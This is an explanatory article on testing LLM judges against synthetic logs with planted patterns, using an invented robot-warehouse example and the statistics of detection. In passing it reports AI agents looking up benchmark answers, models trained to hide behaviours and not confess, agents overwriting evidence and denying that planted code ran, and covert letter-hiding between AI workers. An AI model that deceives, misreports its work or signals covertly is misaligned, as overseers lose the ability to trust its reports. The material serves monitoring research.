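# Calibrating LLM judges against synthetic data with known ground truth

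## Why judges are tested on data with a known answer

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that reads a record and returns a verdict, a score or a description. The user gives it a prompt that sets the task and a rubric that defines the criteria for judging. People use LLM judges to mark answers, compare chatbots and, increasingly, read logs that people don't have time to read. Calibrating a judge against synthetic data means running it on records that an experimenter created to have known answers, and counting its errors.

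An invented example, used again below, is a simulated warehouse where a dozen robots carry shelves. The simulation writes telemetry, a time-stamped log with one line per event that records which robot was involved, where it was, how fast it was moving, and whether it raised an alarm. Robot 4 raises an alarm whenever something blocks its path. Someone wants to know whether robot 7 reacts to those alarms, for example by slowing down a few seconds after each one. The judge reads the several thousand lines from one shift and answers yes or no, with a short explanation.

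A judge may answer "yes" for different reasons. Robot 7 may follow a rule that makes it slow down after robot 4's alarm. Congestion in a shared aisle may hold back both robots, so that alarms and slowdowns occur together even though robot 7 isn't reacting to the alarm. The judge may also have cited three slowdowns that followed alarms, ignored forty alarms with no slowdown after them, and written a convincing explanation. The explanation may read much the same in each case.

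Real judges already do this kind of reading, mostly on the logs of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task using tools such as a web browser). CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for signs of cheating, so it gave the transcripts to a panel of three models with a rubric. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, collected 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of model calls, and used an LLM to inspect the logs from four of their nine benchmarks. They found agents that searched online for a benchmark's answers and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card.

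Findings like these depend on how accurately the judge reads the transcripts, and LLM judges misread in odd ways. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other bodies, warn that a judge sometimes continues the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and sometimes reports content that isn't there. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) says that LLM judges "are not neutral measurement devices". They introduce errors of their own, and someone has to measure those errors before the judges' results mean much.

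### Checking a judge against people

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of records. The people who label the records don't see the judge's verdicts.

Labelling by hand takes a long time even for short texts. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling about 5,000 comments that five models had written on beginners' Python programs. Agent logs take longer. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier dataset of 184 logs that took 84.3 person-hours to label, or about 27 minutes a log. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies web search agents, a failed run averages 65,100 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Reading each run unaided was "prohibitively slow", so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed places where the agent might have gone wrong, and annotators then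 verified, moved or rejected each proposal. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes the human labels depend partly on the model's proposals.

Misses are the most time-consuming errors to find. A person can check the logs that a judge flagged, since there are few of them and the judge has usually cited the lines. Someone looking for misses must read the logs that the judge passed. If one log in a hundred contains the pattern, a person who reads a hundred unflagged logs at 27 minutes each will spend 45 hours and can expect to find one miss at most. Dubois and colleagues still advise sampling the unflagged logs. Kapoor and colleagues had people check only precision, the share of flags that were right, because misses are so hard to find in long transcripts.

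Human labels are also noisy. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts chatbot replies by what happens to a claim after a user disputes it. Its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a kappa of 0.52 with a human expert, while two human experts reached 0.54 with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) uses a simpler yes-or-no label, whether a model gave in, and reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge, though on only 30 items. Both papers attribute much of the disagreement to hard borderline cases, which seems fair. But the labels then can't show whether a judge is right, because even a judge that was always right would contradict one of the annotators wherever two of them differ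 on a yes-or-no question.

Human labels are sometimes better than this. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 between two annotators who reviewed the failed runs. Presumably they agreed more because a failed command is easy to identify. Both annotators also started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised their agreement. The warehouse log contains nothing that easy to identify. A person who scrolls through thousands of positions and speeds can't see robot 7's rule any better than the judge can, and two people who agreed about it might simply share a hunch.

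### Checking a judge against another model

*LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a second model to check the judge when people are too slow "merely shifts the problem up a level". The second model is also a judge, and nobody has measured its errors either.

Using several models from different makers may not expose their mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score legal reasoning alongside three human annotators. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other far more than the annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure), but each model's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators agreed so little that their average is a shaky standard, so the low correlations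 do not prove the models wrong. But the results show that a panel of models can agree for reasons that have little to do with what people see in the text.

Jain and colleagues had more reliable labels to compare with. They asked 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether comments on student code were valid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four models called it invalid raised that to 30.9%, but the researchers needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

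Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates without known answers, using only the pattern of disagreements among several labellers who mark the same items. The standard version of their method assumes that labellers err independently of one another once the true answer is fixed. LLM judges violate this assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. The method treats these shared errors as correct agreement, so it overestimates the judges' accuracy.

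Asking the same judge twice doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found two, both in commercial use, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but were strongly influenced by which of two answers came first.

### Planting the answer

Laboratories that test patients' blood for a virus have long included a positive control, a sample to which someone has added the virus. If the control comes back negative, nobody should trust the day's other negative results.

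The counterpart for a judge is a planted pattern, which is a regularity, fault or behaviour that the experimenter puts into the data. In the warehouse, the experimenter writes robot 7's reaction into the rules of some simulated shifts and leaves it out of others. The shifts without it produce null records, which are made in the same way but contain no planted pattern, and these serve as the clean sample. Any "yes" on a null record is a false alarm. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tests judges on null inputs for the same reason, and is named after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

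Other fields test their methods the same way. Statisticians simulate data from a model whose parameters they have chosen, fit the model to the data, and check whether the fit recovers those parameters. Physicists at gravitational-wave detectors have moved the mirrors to imitate a passing wave, sometimes without telling the analysts, to check whether the search would find it.

The label of a synthetic record is set when the record is constructed, which avoids most of the problems with human labels. Each label costs almost nothing, and there are no annotators to disagree about it. The experimenter can count misses as easily as false alarms, and can make a rare pattern as common as the test requires. Dubois and colleagues suggest synthetic data for this last case, when real logs contain too few examples of some category.

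Experimenters can also build a known answer into the task without planting errors. Ma and colleagues give teams of AI agents escape-room puzzles assembled from small tasks with known solutions, so a program can mark every step of 5,200 logs as right or wrong by comparing it with what the step should have produced. The agents make the mistakes themselves, so the faults are more natural than planted ones, but the experimenter cannot decide which faults occur or how obvious they are.

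### What "calibration" means

Writers on LLM judges use the word calibration for three different things, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the evidence.

Calibration can mean that a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the verdicts it marks "80% sure" are correct. Weather forecasters use the word this way. Dubois and colleagues caution that models may judge their own confidence poorly, which matters for a system like CAISI's, where each reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10.

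It can also mean the measurement of error rates, as when a shopkeeper puts known weights on a scale and notes how far off the reading is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, speak of a "calibration dataset" in this sense: items for which both the true label and the judge's verdict are available. (They take human labels as the truth and assume that someone has already settled any disagreement among the humans.)

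"Calibrating" a judge can also mean tuning it by rewording the prompt, adding examples to the rubric or changing the score threshold for flagging. For example, CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of 5 or more, a threshold someone could tune.

Good calibration of one kind does not guarantee the others. If half the logs in a set contain the pattern, a judge that answers "yes, 50% sure" every time has perfectly calibrated confidence, but its verdicts don't distinguish the logs that contain the pattern from those that don't. Tuning changes the judge, so error rates measured beforehand no longer describe it. Changing the model has the same effect, and Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole set-up again afterwards. From here on, calibration means measuring error rates on items with known answers. The results may then guide changes to the prompt or threshold, or a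 correction to the rates that the judge reports.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, the experimenter makes 100 warehouse logs, plants the reaction in 40 and leaves it out of the other 60. The judge reads them all.

| | Judge flags a reaction | Judge flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction planted | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Null record | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of records with the pattern that the judge flags, here 30/40 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of records without the pattern that the judge does not flag, here 54/60 = 0.90. The base rate is the share of records that have the pattern, here 40/100. The base rate does not depend on the judge, and in a planted test the experimenter chooses it.

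Youden's J combines the judge's two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65

J also equals the rate at which the judge flags cases where the pattern is present minus the rate at which it flags cases where the pattern is absent (0.75 − 0.10). A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, which is also the average J of a coin toss. J can be negative, in which case reversing the judge's verdicts would make it positive.

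Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead when the pattern is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are violations. The first has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85; the second has 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because it does better on the harmless items, which outnumber violations eleven to one. The first has the higher J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), at 0.61 against 0.49. Jain and colleagues tested judges on code comments, only about 7.5% of which were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid comments and catches 25% of the invalid ones is therefore right about 91% of the time, but has a J of 0.21.

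J gives both error rates the same weight, so someone who must send an engineer to investigate every flag may reasonably prefer the judge with fewer false alarms. Collot and colleagues recommend J for comparing how common a behaviour is in different models, where both kinds of error distort the comparison.

Suppose the judge from the table is run on 1,000 logs from a real warehouse, and robot 7 reacts in 20 of them. At the same error rates, the judge flags 15 of the 20 logs with a reaction and 98 of the 980 without one. It flags 11.3% of the logs when the true rate is 2%, and only 15 of its 113 flags are correct. The warehouse owner sees only the 113 flags, but if she knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity, she could correct the 11.3% to about 2%.

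But she would have to know them for her own logs, and the 0.75 and the 0.90 come from logs that someone built. The judge may do worse on real logs, because a planted reaction may be cruder than anything a real robot does, and a simulated null shift may lack the traffic jams and sensor faults that set off false alarms in a real one. It may also do better, because the simulation may leave out context the judge would have used.

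## Planting a pattern in a toy environment and its logs

Experimenters make records with known answers in four main ways. They write a program that generates the record from a rule, edit an existing record in a fixed way, ask a language model to write a record with a given fault, or save the logs of an agent they have instructed or trained to behave in a certain way. Records from a model or an agent usually look more natural than a program's output, but their labels are harder to verify.

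### Where the label comes from

A program can fix the answer before it generates any text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes synthetic legal communications this way. Its code first draws a specification, with a legal matter, a deadline and the office that should receive the letter. It then applies fixed rules to the specification to get the labels, and produces the text last. The text could still leave out something the label depends on. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with templates. Each fact has its own fixed phrase, so a program can read all the facts back from the finished memo, and the wording depends only on those facts.

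Such a label is correct by the experimenter's definition, which may be too narrow. *SPECTRA* (2026), which builds synthetic test collections for search engines, warns that search systems can overfit to a simulator's narrow definition of relevance. Likewise, if a simulated robot "reacts" only by changing its route within 30 seconds, a good score shows only that the judge can find reactions of that kind.

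A deterministic edit starts from a record known to be correct and changes one thing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, scripted a customer-support agent that always follows the refund procedure, then altered a single step. In some runs the agent skips the eligibility check before paying a refund, and in others it adds an invented promise to its reply. The altered steps ran again in the simulated support desk, so an invented product code caused a real failed lookup in the log. Each of the 300 faulty runs is labeled with the type of fault, the step where it happened and the clean run it came from.

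A program can check that such an edit took place. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, set out to replace the first number in each of 50 sentences, deliberately let the replacement fail in 20, and found all 20 failures by comparing each sentence with its original. The comparison can't show that the original was correct, or that the change amounts to a fault. An edit can also introduce inconsistencies. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent pays out the wrong sum but its reply states the authorised one, because the reply comes from the clean run. A real agent tested in the same support desk always stated the sum it had paid, so the mismatch gives a judge that reads the steps an extra clue in the edited runs.

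When a model writes the record, the label states what the model was told to write, and the model may not have followed that instruction. For *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote reasoning transcripts for 215 scenarios, each from a character sheet that specified the decision to reach. A model judge's verdicts matched the intended labels on 1,284 of 1,287 transcripts, though the judge could also be wrong. Ballı points out that string comparison can't show whether a model-written answer contains the requested fault, so a person has to read a sample.

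Training lets an experimenter shape a model's habits, but not determine what it does on each occasion. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, using either example transcripts or synthetic documents. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. A model trained this way may still show no trace of the behaviour in a given conversation. An agent instructed to sabotage a task may likewise refuse, or try and fail. Each log therefore needs its own label, from a source that recorded what happened.

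Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, built an environment that provides such labels. They gave an agent a small data-processing job in a folder that also held a Python file with the same name as one of Python's standard modules. A program the agent ran from that folder could load the local file instead of the standard module. The file would then write a harmless marker to disk and pass on the real module's functions, so the job still worked. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file the agent or its programs created, changed, deleted or renamed. The researchers counted the planted code as having run only if both the monitor's record and the agent's command history showed it.

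The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials with 15 models. Agents deleted or overwrote the marker in ten of those trials, and in another trial an agent wrote its own report to the marker's location without running the planted code. Someone who looked only at the final folder could have mislabelled all 11 trials. The agents' final reports were no better as labels, because agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of the 62 trials, and in three of those they denied that the code had run. Although the study tested agents, its logs would also suit a test of judges, with the monitor's record as the answer key.

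### Building the warehouse

In the invented warehouse, robot 7 reacts to robot 4's alarms by doing something more or less often. No single line of the log is wrong, so an experimenter has to plant the reaction with a program that simulates whole shifts rather than by altering one step.

The program starts with the state of the world: the time, the blocked places on the floor, and each robot's position, speed, load and planned route. It divides an eight-hour shift into 960 windows of 30 seconds. In each window it moves the robots and assigns new jobs. At the start of 40 of the windows, something blocks robot 4's path and the robot raises an alarm.

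The hidden rule affects route changes, which are easier to count than slowdowns. In any given window, robot 7 has a 0.2 probability of changing its route for ordinary reasons, such as a new job. In a shift with the planted pattern, the probability of a route change rises to 0.5 in windows that begin with an alarm from robot 4. Robot 7 then changes route after about 20 of the 40 alarms instead of about 8.

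The program writes an event log from the world state. Part of it might look like this:

```
09:14:00  robot 04  aisle C3  0.0 m/s  ALARM
09:14:06  robot 11  aisle F1  1.2 m/s  PICKUP
09:14:19  robot 07  aisle C5  0.9 m/s  REROUTE
09:14:27  robot 02  aisle A4  1.1 m/s  POSITION
```

Nobody could tell from these lines whether robot 7 reacted to the alarm or changed route for some other reason. *Reproducibility in Event-Log Research* (2026) presents a log generator with planted sequences of events. It lists features that a synthetic log should share with real ones, including the distribution of time stamps, the relationships between events, and the amount of noise. In the warehouse, this might mean that jobs arrive in bursts and position reports sometimes go missing.

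The judge gets the log, a floor plan and an explanation of the event codes, and is asked whether robot 7 reacts to robot 4's alarms. The experimenter withholds the rule, the label and the program's internal variables. A debugging field that records why a robot changed route, or a file name such as "planted_017", can easily give the answer away by accident. Ordinary names can too, since a judge might guess what a robot called "follower" does. *Narrow Decision Models* replaces 30% of the names of its answer options with opaque codes, so that only the descriptions identify those options.

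Null records come from the same program, with the probability after an alarm set back to 0.2. They need the same number of alarms and the same format as the records with planted shifts. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) applies this principle to judges that look at images of simulated rooms. It turns a success into a failure by changing the effect of an action while keeping the sequence of actions the same, so a judge that looks only at which actions occurred can't tell the two apart.

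A harder null record contains a distractor, a pattern that resembles the planted one but has a different cause, such as congestion. Suppose the aisle that both robots use is crowded in a quarter of the windows, and robot 7 changes route with probability 0.5 when it is crowded and 0.1 when it is clear. Its average rate over the shift is still 0.2. But robot 4 gets stuck more often when the aisle is crowded, so 30 of its 40 alarms come from crowded windows. Robot 7 will then change route after about 16 of the 40 alarms, twice its average rate, without reacting to any of them. To answer "no" for the right reason, the judge has to compare the alarm windows with equally crowded windows that had no alarm, which it can do only if the log shows where the other robots were. The planted shifts need similar crowding, or the judge could infer the label from crowding alone.

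*An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) includes lookalikes of this sort. The researchers tested whether an agent could tell errors in validation software from unusual data. They altered the validation results in some batches of 200 files and left 15 other batches alone. Some of the unaltered batches had statistics like those of the faulty ones, for instance because their materials really lacked hydrogen atoms.

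A random seed, the number from which the program generates chance events, makes each shift repeatable. Running the same seed with and without the rule gives a matched pair of shifts with the same jobs, blockages and alarms. The two shifts gradually diverge once robot 7 takes a different route, because it then gets in the way of different robots. They diverge much faster if all the robots share one stream of random numbers, because a single extra draw changes every later event. Each robot should therefore have its own stream. Shifts used to tune the judge's prompt are no longer a fair test, so the final test needs new seeds. The materials researchers likewise fixed their prompts on one pool of files and reported results from another.

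### How much the log can show

A judge may miss the reaction because it read the log badly, or because by chance the log hardly shows it. A reference detector, a statistical test built around the planted rule, helps to separate these cases. For the warehouse it counts the alarm windows in which robot 7 changed route and flags the shift if there are 13 or more. If robot 7 changes route after each alarm with probability p, independently of what it did after the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of a flag:

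P(flag) = Σ C(40, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 13 to 40

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 40 alarms.

| Probability of a change of route after an alarm | Expected changes after 40 alarms | Shifts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (null record) | 8 | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 42.3% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 87.1% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 99.2% |

Thirteen is the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 5%; a threshold of 12 gives 8.8%. If the rule affects only those 40 windows and the shifts are otherwise alike, a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 implies that no other test of the log can catch more planted shifts without raising more false alarms.

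The table shows that detection depends heavily on pattern strength, meaning how far the planted pattern moves the data away from a null record. At 0.5, the log nearly always contains enough evidence to reveal the reaction, so a judge that misses a quarter of the planted shifts is missing reactions that a simple count would have found. At 0.3, the detector itself misses 58% of them, so a judge that catches 40% with about 4% false alarms has done almost as well as possible. To catch 95% of shifts at 0.3 with 5% false alarms, the detector would need about 200 alarms per shift. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model of humanitarian-aid decisions on a synthetic population, cites proofs that planted structure can be unrecoverable by any method below a certain threshold.

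The same reasoning applies to single shifts. If half the shifts contain the planted reaction at 0.5, the odds that a shift with k changes of route is a planted one are

2.5ᵏ × 0.625⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

because each change is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely under the planted rule, and each alarm without a change is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. With 14 changes the probability is 65%, with 13 it is 31%, and with 11 it is only 3%. Now and then a planted shift will produce just 11 changes. A judge that answers "no" has then given the most reasonable answer, although the answer key counts it as a miss.

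Dai and colleagues calculate such probabilities for all their records and use them to find the lowest error rate that any reader of the visible text could achieve. A judge that clearly beats this limit must have found the answer some other way. When they gave an agent access to the labelled test cases, it could reach 100% accuracy, more than could be expected from the text alone, and its programs often looked up the answers. The warehouse has a similar limit. A sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90 would be mediocre for a judge on shifts planted at 0.5 but suspicious on shifts planted at 0.3, because the detector catches only about 58% of those at the same false-alarm rate.

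The detector has a small advantage over the judge because it uses the ordinary rate of 0.2, which the judge must estimate from the 920 windows without an alarm. The standard error of that estimate is only about 0.013, compared with 0.063 for the rate after 40 alarms. The detector's larger advantage is that it tests only robots 4 and 7. Checking whether any robot reacts to any other would mean testing 132 pairs, counting each direction separately. With 40 alarms from every robot, a threshold of 13 would flag between five and six pairs by chance, on average.

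The judge may also read only part of the log. Four of the six fault types in Mohammadi's test leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that reads only the customer's request and that reply gets the same text as in the clean run, so it cannot detect those 200 faults however capable it is. Mohammadi therefore labels each fault by whether it appears in the part of the record the judge reads. A miss counts against the judge only if that part contains enough information to show the pattern.

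### Other kinds of pattern

The program might plant drift, a gradual change over time, by slowing robot 7 by 3% over the shift, as if a wheel were wearing out. Suppose each of the 960 windows yields one speed reading and the readings scatter by about 10% around the average. The decline is then hard to see, but fitting a straight line to the readings detects it in about 85% of shifts, with a 5% false alarm rate. In the null records, the average speed stays constant and the scatter is the same. A speed that dips at midday and recovers makes a good distractor.

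A dependency can also be conditional. Robot 7 might react to alarms only while it carries a shelf. If it is loaded for half of the 40 alarms, the usual threshold of 13 or more route changes catches about 70% of the planted shifts. A detector that looks only at the 20 loaded windows and flags eight or more route changes catches 87%, with a lower false-positive rate (3.2%). A judge that doesn't separate loaded from empty windows will therefore miss shifts that can be detected from the log. The experimenter should record the condition as part of the answer, because "robot 7 reacts to alarms" is only partly correct without it.

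*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) puts both drift and a conditional rule into a grid game. A language model plays on a map set by a random seed, and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. The player sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, and some squares may be shown incorrectly. A few squares are rule tiles. If the player's energy is high, using a rule tile yields a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Every 100 steps the player's abilities change. For example, its moves might fail more often even though the map looks the same. The game doesn't disclose the rules, but it logs notable events with the action taken, whether it succeeded, and any reward or penalty.

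Five models played the game, but nobody used its logs to test a judge. Anyone who wanted to would need to remove the "ENV SHIFT" entries that mark some of the planted changes, because a judge could simply copy the answer from them. The judge would also need logs from many games, because each map starts with only two rule tiles, too few to reveal a rule that works half the time. The successful games of the four stronger models lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, depending on the model and the size of the map, so many of them presumably ended before the drift's first change at step 100. The labels would therefore need to record whether the drift happened in each game, rather than whether it was switched on.

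A rare event is simpler to plant. Robot 7 might drive through a closed aisle once in a shift, and the answer key gives the time. If the log records the robot's position and the judge has a list of closed aisles, a short program can find the event every time, so any miss is the judge's error. The event should fall early in some shifts and late in others, in case the judge reads some parts of a long log less carefully. However, the short program finds only what it was written to find. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, because no rule covered the order of the tool calls or the content of the reply.

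Coordination between agents appears in the relationship between their records. Robots 4 and 7 might follow a shared timetable that keeps them out of the same aisle at the same time, while each robot's movements look ordinary on their own. An experimenter can make a null record by combining robot 4's movements from one shift with robot 7's from another, which preserves each robot's habits but removes the link between them. The experimenter again has to account for congestion, because robots that merely avoid a crowded aisle also tend to stay apart.

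Dai and colleagues plant covert coordination. In one of their simulated worlds, an AI worker files reports under names that other agents can read. Each name contains a string of random letters, and in half of the reports the worker hides a secret letter in the string, at a position that depends on the type of report. An honest worker's random letters sometimes match the secret by chance, so two identical records can have different labels. Even someone who knew the rule and the secret letter would therefore misclassify 1.9% of the reports. The lowest possible error rises to 7.4% if the secret can be narrowed down from the record only to a range of about four letters, and to 14.5% if the range is about eight.

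### Rules that nobody could remember

A judge may also guess the right answer without reading the log. Robots in real warehouses avoid trouble, so a judge could assume that robot 7 reacts to alarms. Null records expose a judge that gives this answer every time. They help less with an open question, such as what robot 7 does after an alarm, because a plausible guess could match the planted rule. The experimenter can make guessing harder by planting a rule that common sense wouldn't suggest, such as robot 7 becoming less likely to change its route after an alarm.

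Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, deal with this problem in science, where language models have read the textbooks. They collected 118 research problems with published formulas and real data. For each one they built a "parallel world", a simulator that follows an altered version of a published formula. For example, they added a term to a formula for ground motion in earthquakes, so that the shaking weakens further with distance. AI agents proposed the alterations, and a separate judge picked one that was simple and physically plausible. The researchers then fitted the new formula's constants to the real data to keep the simulated measurements in a realistic range.

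They took the noise from the real data too, using the differences between the measurements and the fitted formula. Where this noise would have hidden the law, they scaled it down, aiming for the law to explain at least 90% of the variation. The model under test starts with no data, chooses which measurements to request within a fixed budget, and then submits a formula. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the submission with the hidden formula. The judge's scores agreed well with the majority view of five human experts (a weighted kappa of 0.84).

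The models could still get part of the answer from memory. The researchers first asked fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to write down the published formulas without seeing any data. All fourteen could do this for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The models recovered at least the published part of the hidden law in 92% of attempts on the 11 familiar problems, compared with 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they knew the original. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a substance, all fourteen models found the published formula, but none found the full altered version.

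## Scoring whether the judge recovered the pattern

A log with a planted pattern can test a judge on three tasks, each harder than the last. Detection means determining whether there is a pattern. Localisation means finding where it is, for example which robot reacts or at which step an agent went wrong. Description means stating the rule. Each task needs its own score because guessing gives a different baseline on each, and a judge that does well on one may do badly on the next.

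### Detection

In the invented warehouse, the experimenter gives the judge 400 new shifts. Half of them are null records. In the other half, robot 7 changes route after robot 4's alarms with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The judge flags 180 of the 200 planted shifts and 10 of the 200 null ones:

sensitivity = 180/200 = 0.90

specificity = 190/200 = 0.95

J = 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85

Guessing would have a J of about 0, and the reference detector would have a J of about 0.95 on the same shifts. The judge is therefore good, but it misses about one planted shift in ten.

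Another 400 shifts would give slightly different figures. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, runs from 0.85 to 0.93 for the sensitivity and from 0.91 to 0.97 for the specificity. If the 400 shifts are independent, the standard error of J is

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.95 × 0.05/200) ≈ 0.026

which gives an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.90. The earlier example with only 100 logs had a J of 0.65, and its interval would run from 0.50 to 0.80. That is too wide to choose between two decent judges.

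The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to count unusable verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' study of comments on student code, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs had missing or mismatched fields. Suppose the warehouse judge had flagged 170 planted shifts, passed 10 and returned garbled output for 20. Its sensitivity would be 94% if the garbled outputs were excluded and 85% if they were counted as misses. Someone who relies on the judge to find reactions should use the 85% figure.

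### Accuracy and the judge that always gives the same answer

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often language models invent references. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the methods and pass marks before collecting data. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed the ones the program couldn't confirm. The judge had to reach 90% agreement with labels Naboulsi had assigned by hand without seeing its verdicts. It reached 96% on 50 citations.

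However, 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The actual judge classified four more citations correctly. If the two were equally good, the probability that all four differences would favour the same one is 2 × ½⁴ = 0.125, which is the p-value that Naboulsi reports. The sample contained only six fabrications, so even a judge that caught all six would have a 95% interval for its sensitivity that reached down to 0.61.

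Naboulsi then labelled 150 more citations, chosen so that 73 of them were fabricated. After weighting, accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for always answering "real", a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00006). The citations came from a different collection and the labelling rules were stricter, so the fall from 96% doesn't mean the judge got worse. The 71.9% is better evidence than the 96%, because this time a judge that ignored the citations would have done much worse. But one person assigned all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second labeller would have disagreed.

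The judges that Jain and colleagues tested come close to always giving the same answer, a tendency the researchers call "agreeableness bias". Because so few of the comments were invalid, accuracy ranks the judges in the wrong order:

| Judge | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments caught | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "valid" | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Typical judge (approximate) | 96% | 25% | 91% | 0.21 |
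| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 0.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer valid comments than any other model, which greatly lowered its accuracy because most comments were valid. It still separated valid from invalid comments better than the typical judge did. The estimated share of valid comments also depended on the choice of judge. According to the human labels, 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, but the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

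Judges can also err in the opposite direction, by reporting failure too often. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used Mistral-24B to judge whether customer-service agents had failed at their tasks, and it labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Because 596 of the 660 runs were failures, a judge that always gave that label would be right 90% of the time. The researchers also tested whether the probability the model assigned to its verdict was more informative, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Mistral-24B scored 0.433 (interval 0.358 to 0.501), no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

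A judge that returns a confidence or a score needs a threshold before anyone can calculate J. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest J on labelled data separate from the final test.

### Detection at different pattern strengths

The sensitivity of 0.90 applies to one pattern strength. Suppose the experimenter repeats the test with weaker reactions. The judge's results below are invented, and the reference detector's results come from the earlier table.

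| Probability of a change of route after an alarm | Judge flags | Reference detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (null record) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 70 of 200 (35%) | 42.3% |
| 0.4 | 148 of 200 (74%) | 87.1% |
| 0.5 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 99.2% |

The judge's 35% is only 7 points below the detector's 42%, so it is less of a failure than it looks on its own. The interval for the 35% runs from 29% to 42%, so the gap might be mostly luck. Running the detector on the same 200 shifts and comparing the verdicts one by one would settle this better than comparing two percentages. At 0.4, the 13-point gap is too large to be luck, so the judge is clearly missing evidence.

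Plotting the share of flagged shifts against pattern strength gives a detection curve. The left end, where there is no pattern, gives the false alarm rate. Further right, the curve shows how strong a pattern must be before the judge usually flags it. Linear interpolation between the points in the table puts the 50% mark at a strength of about 0.34 for the judge and about 0.32 for the detector. The right end shows whether the judge still misses very strong patterns.

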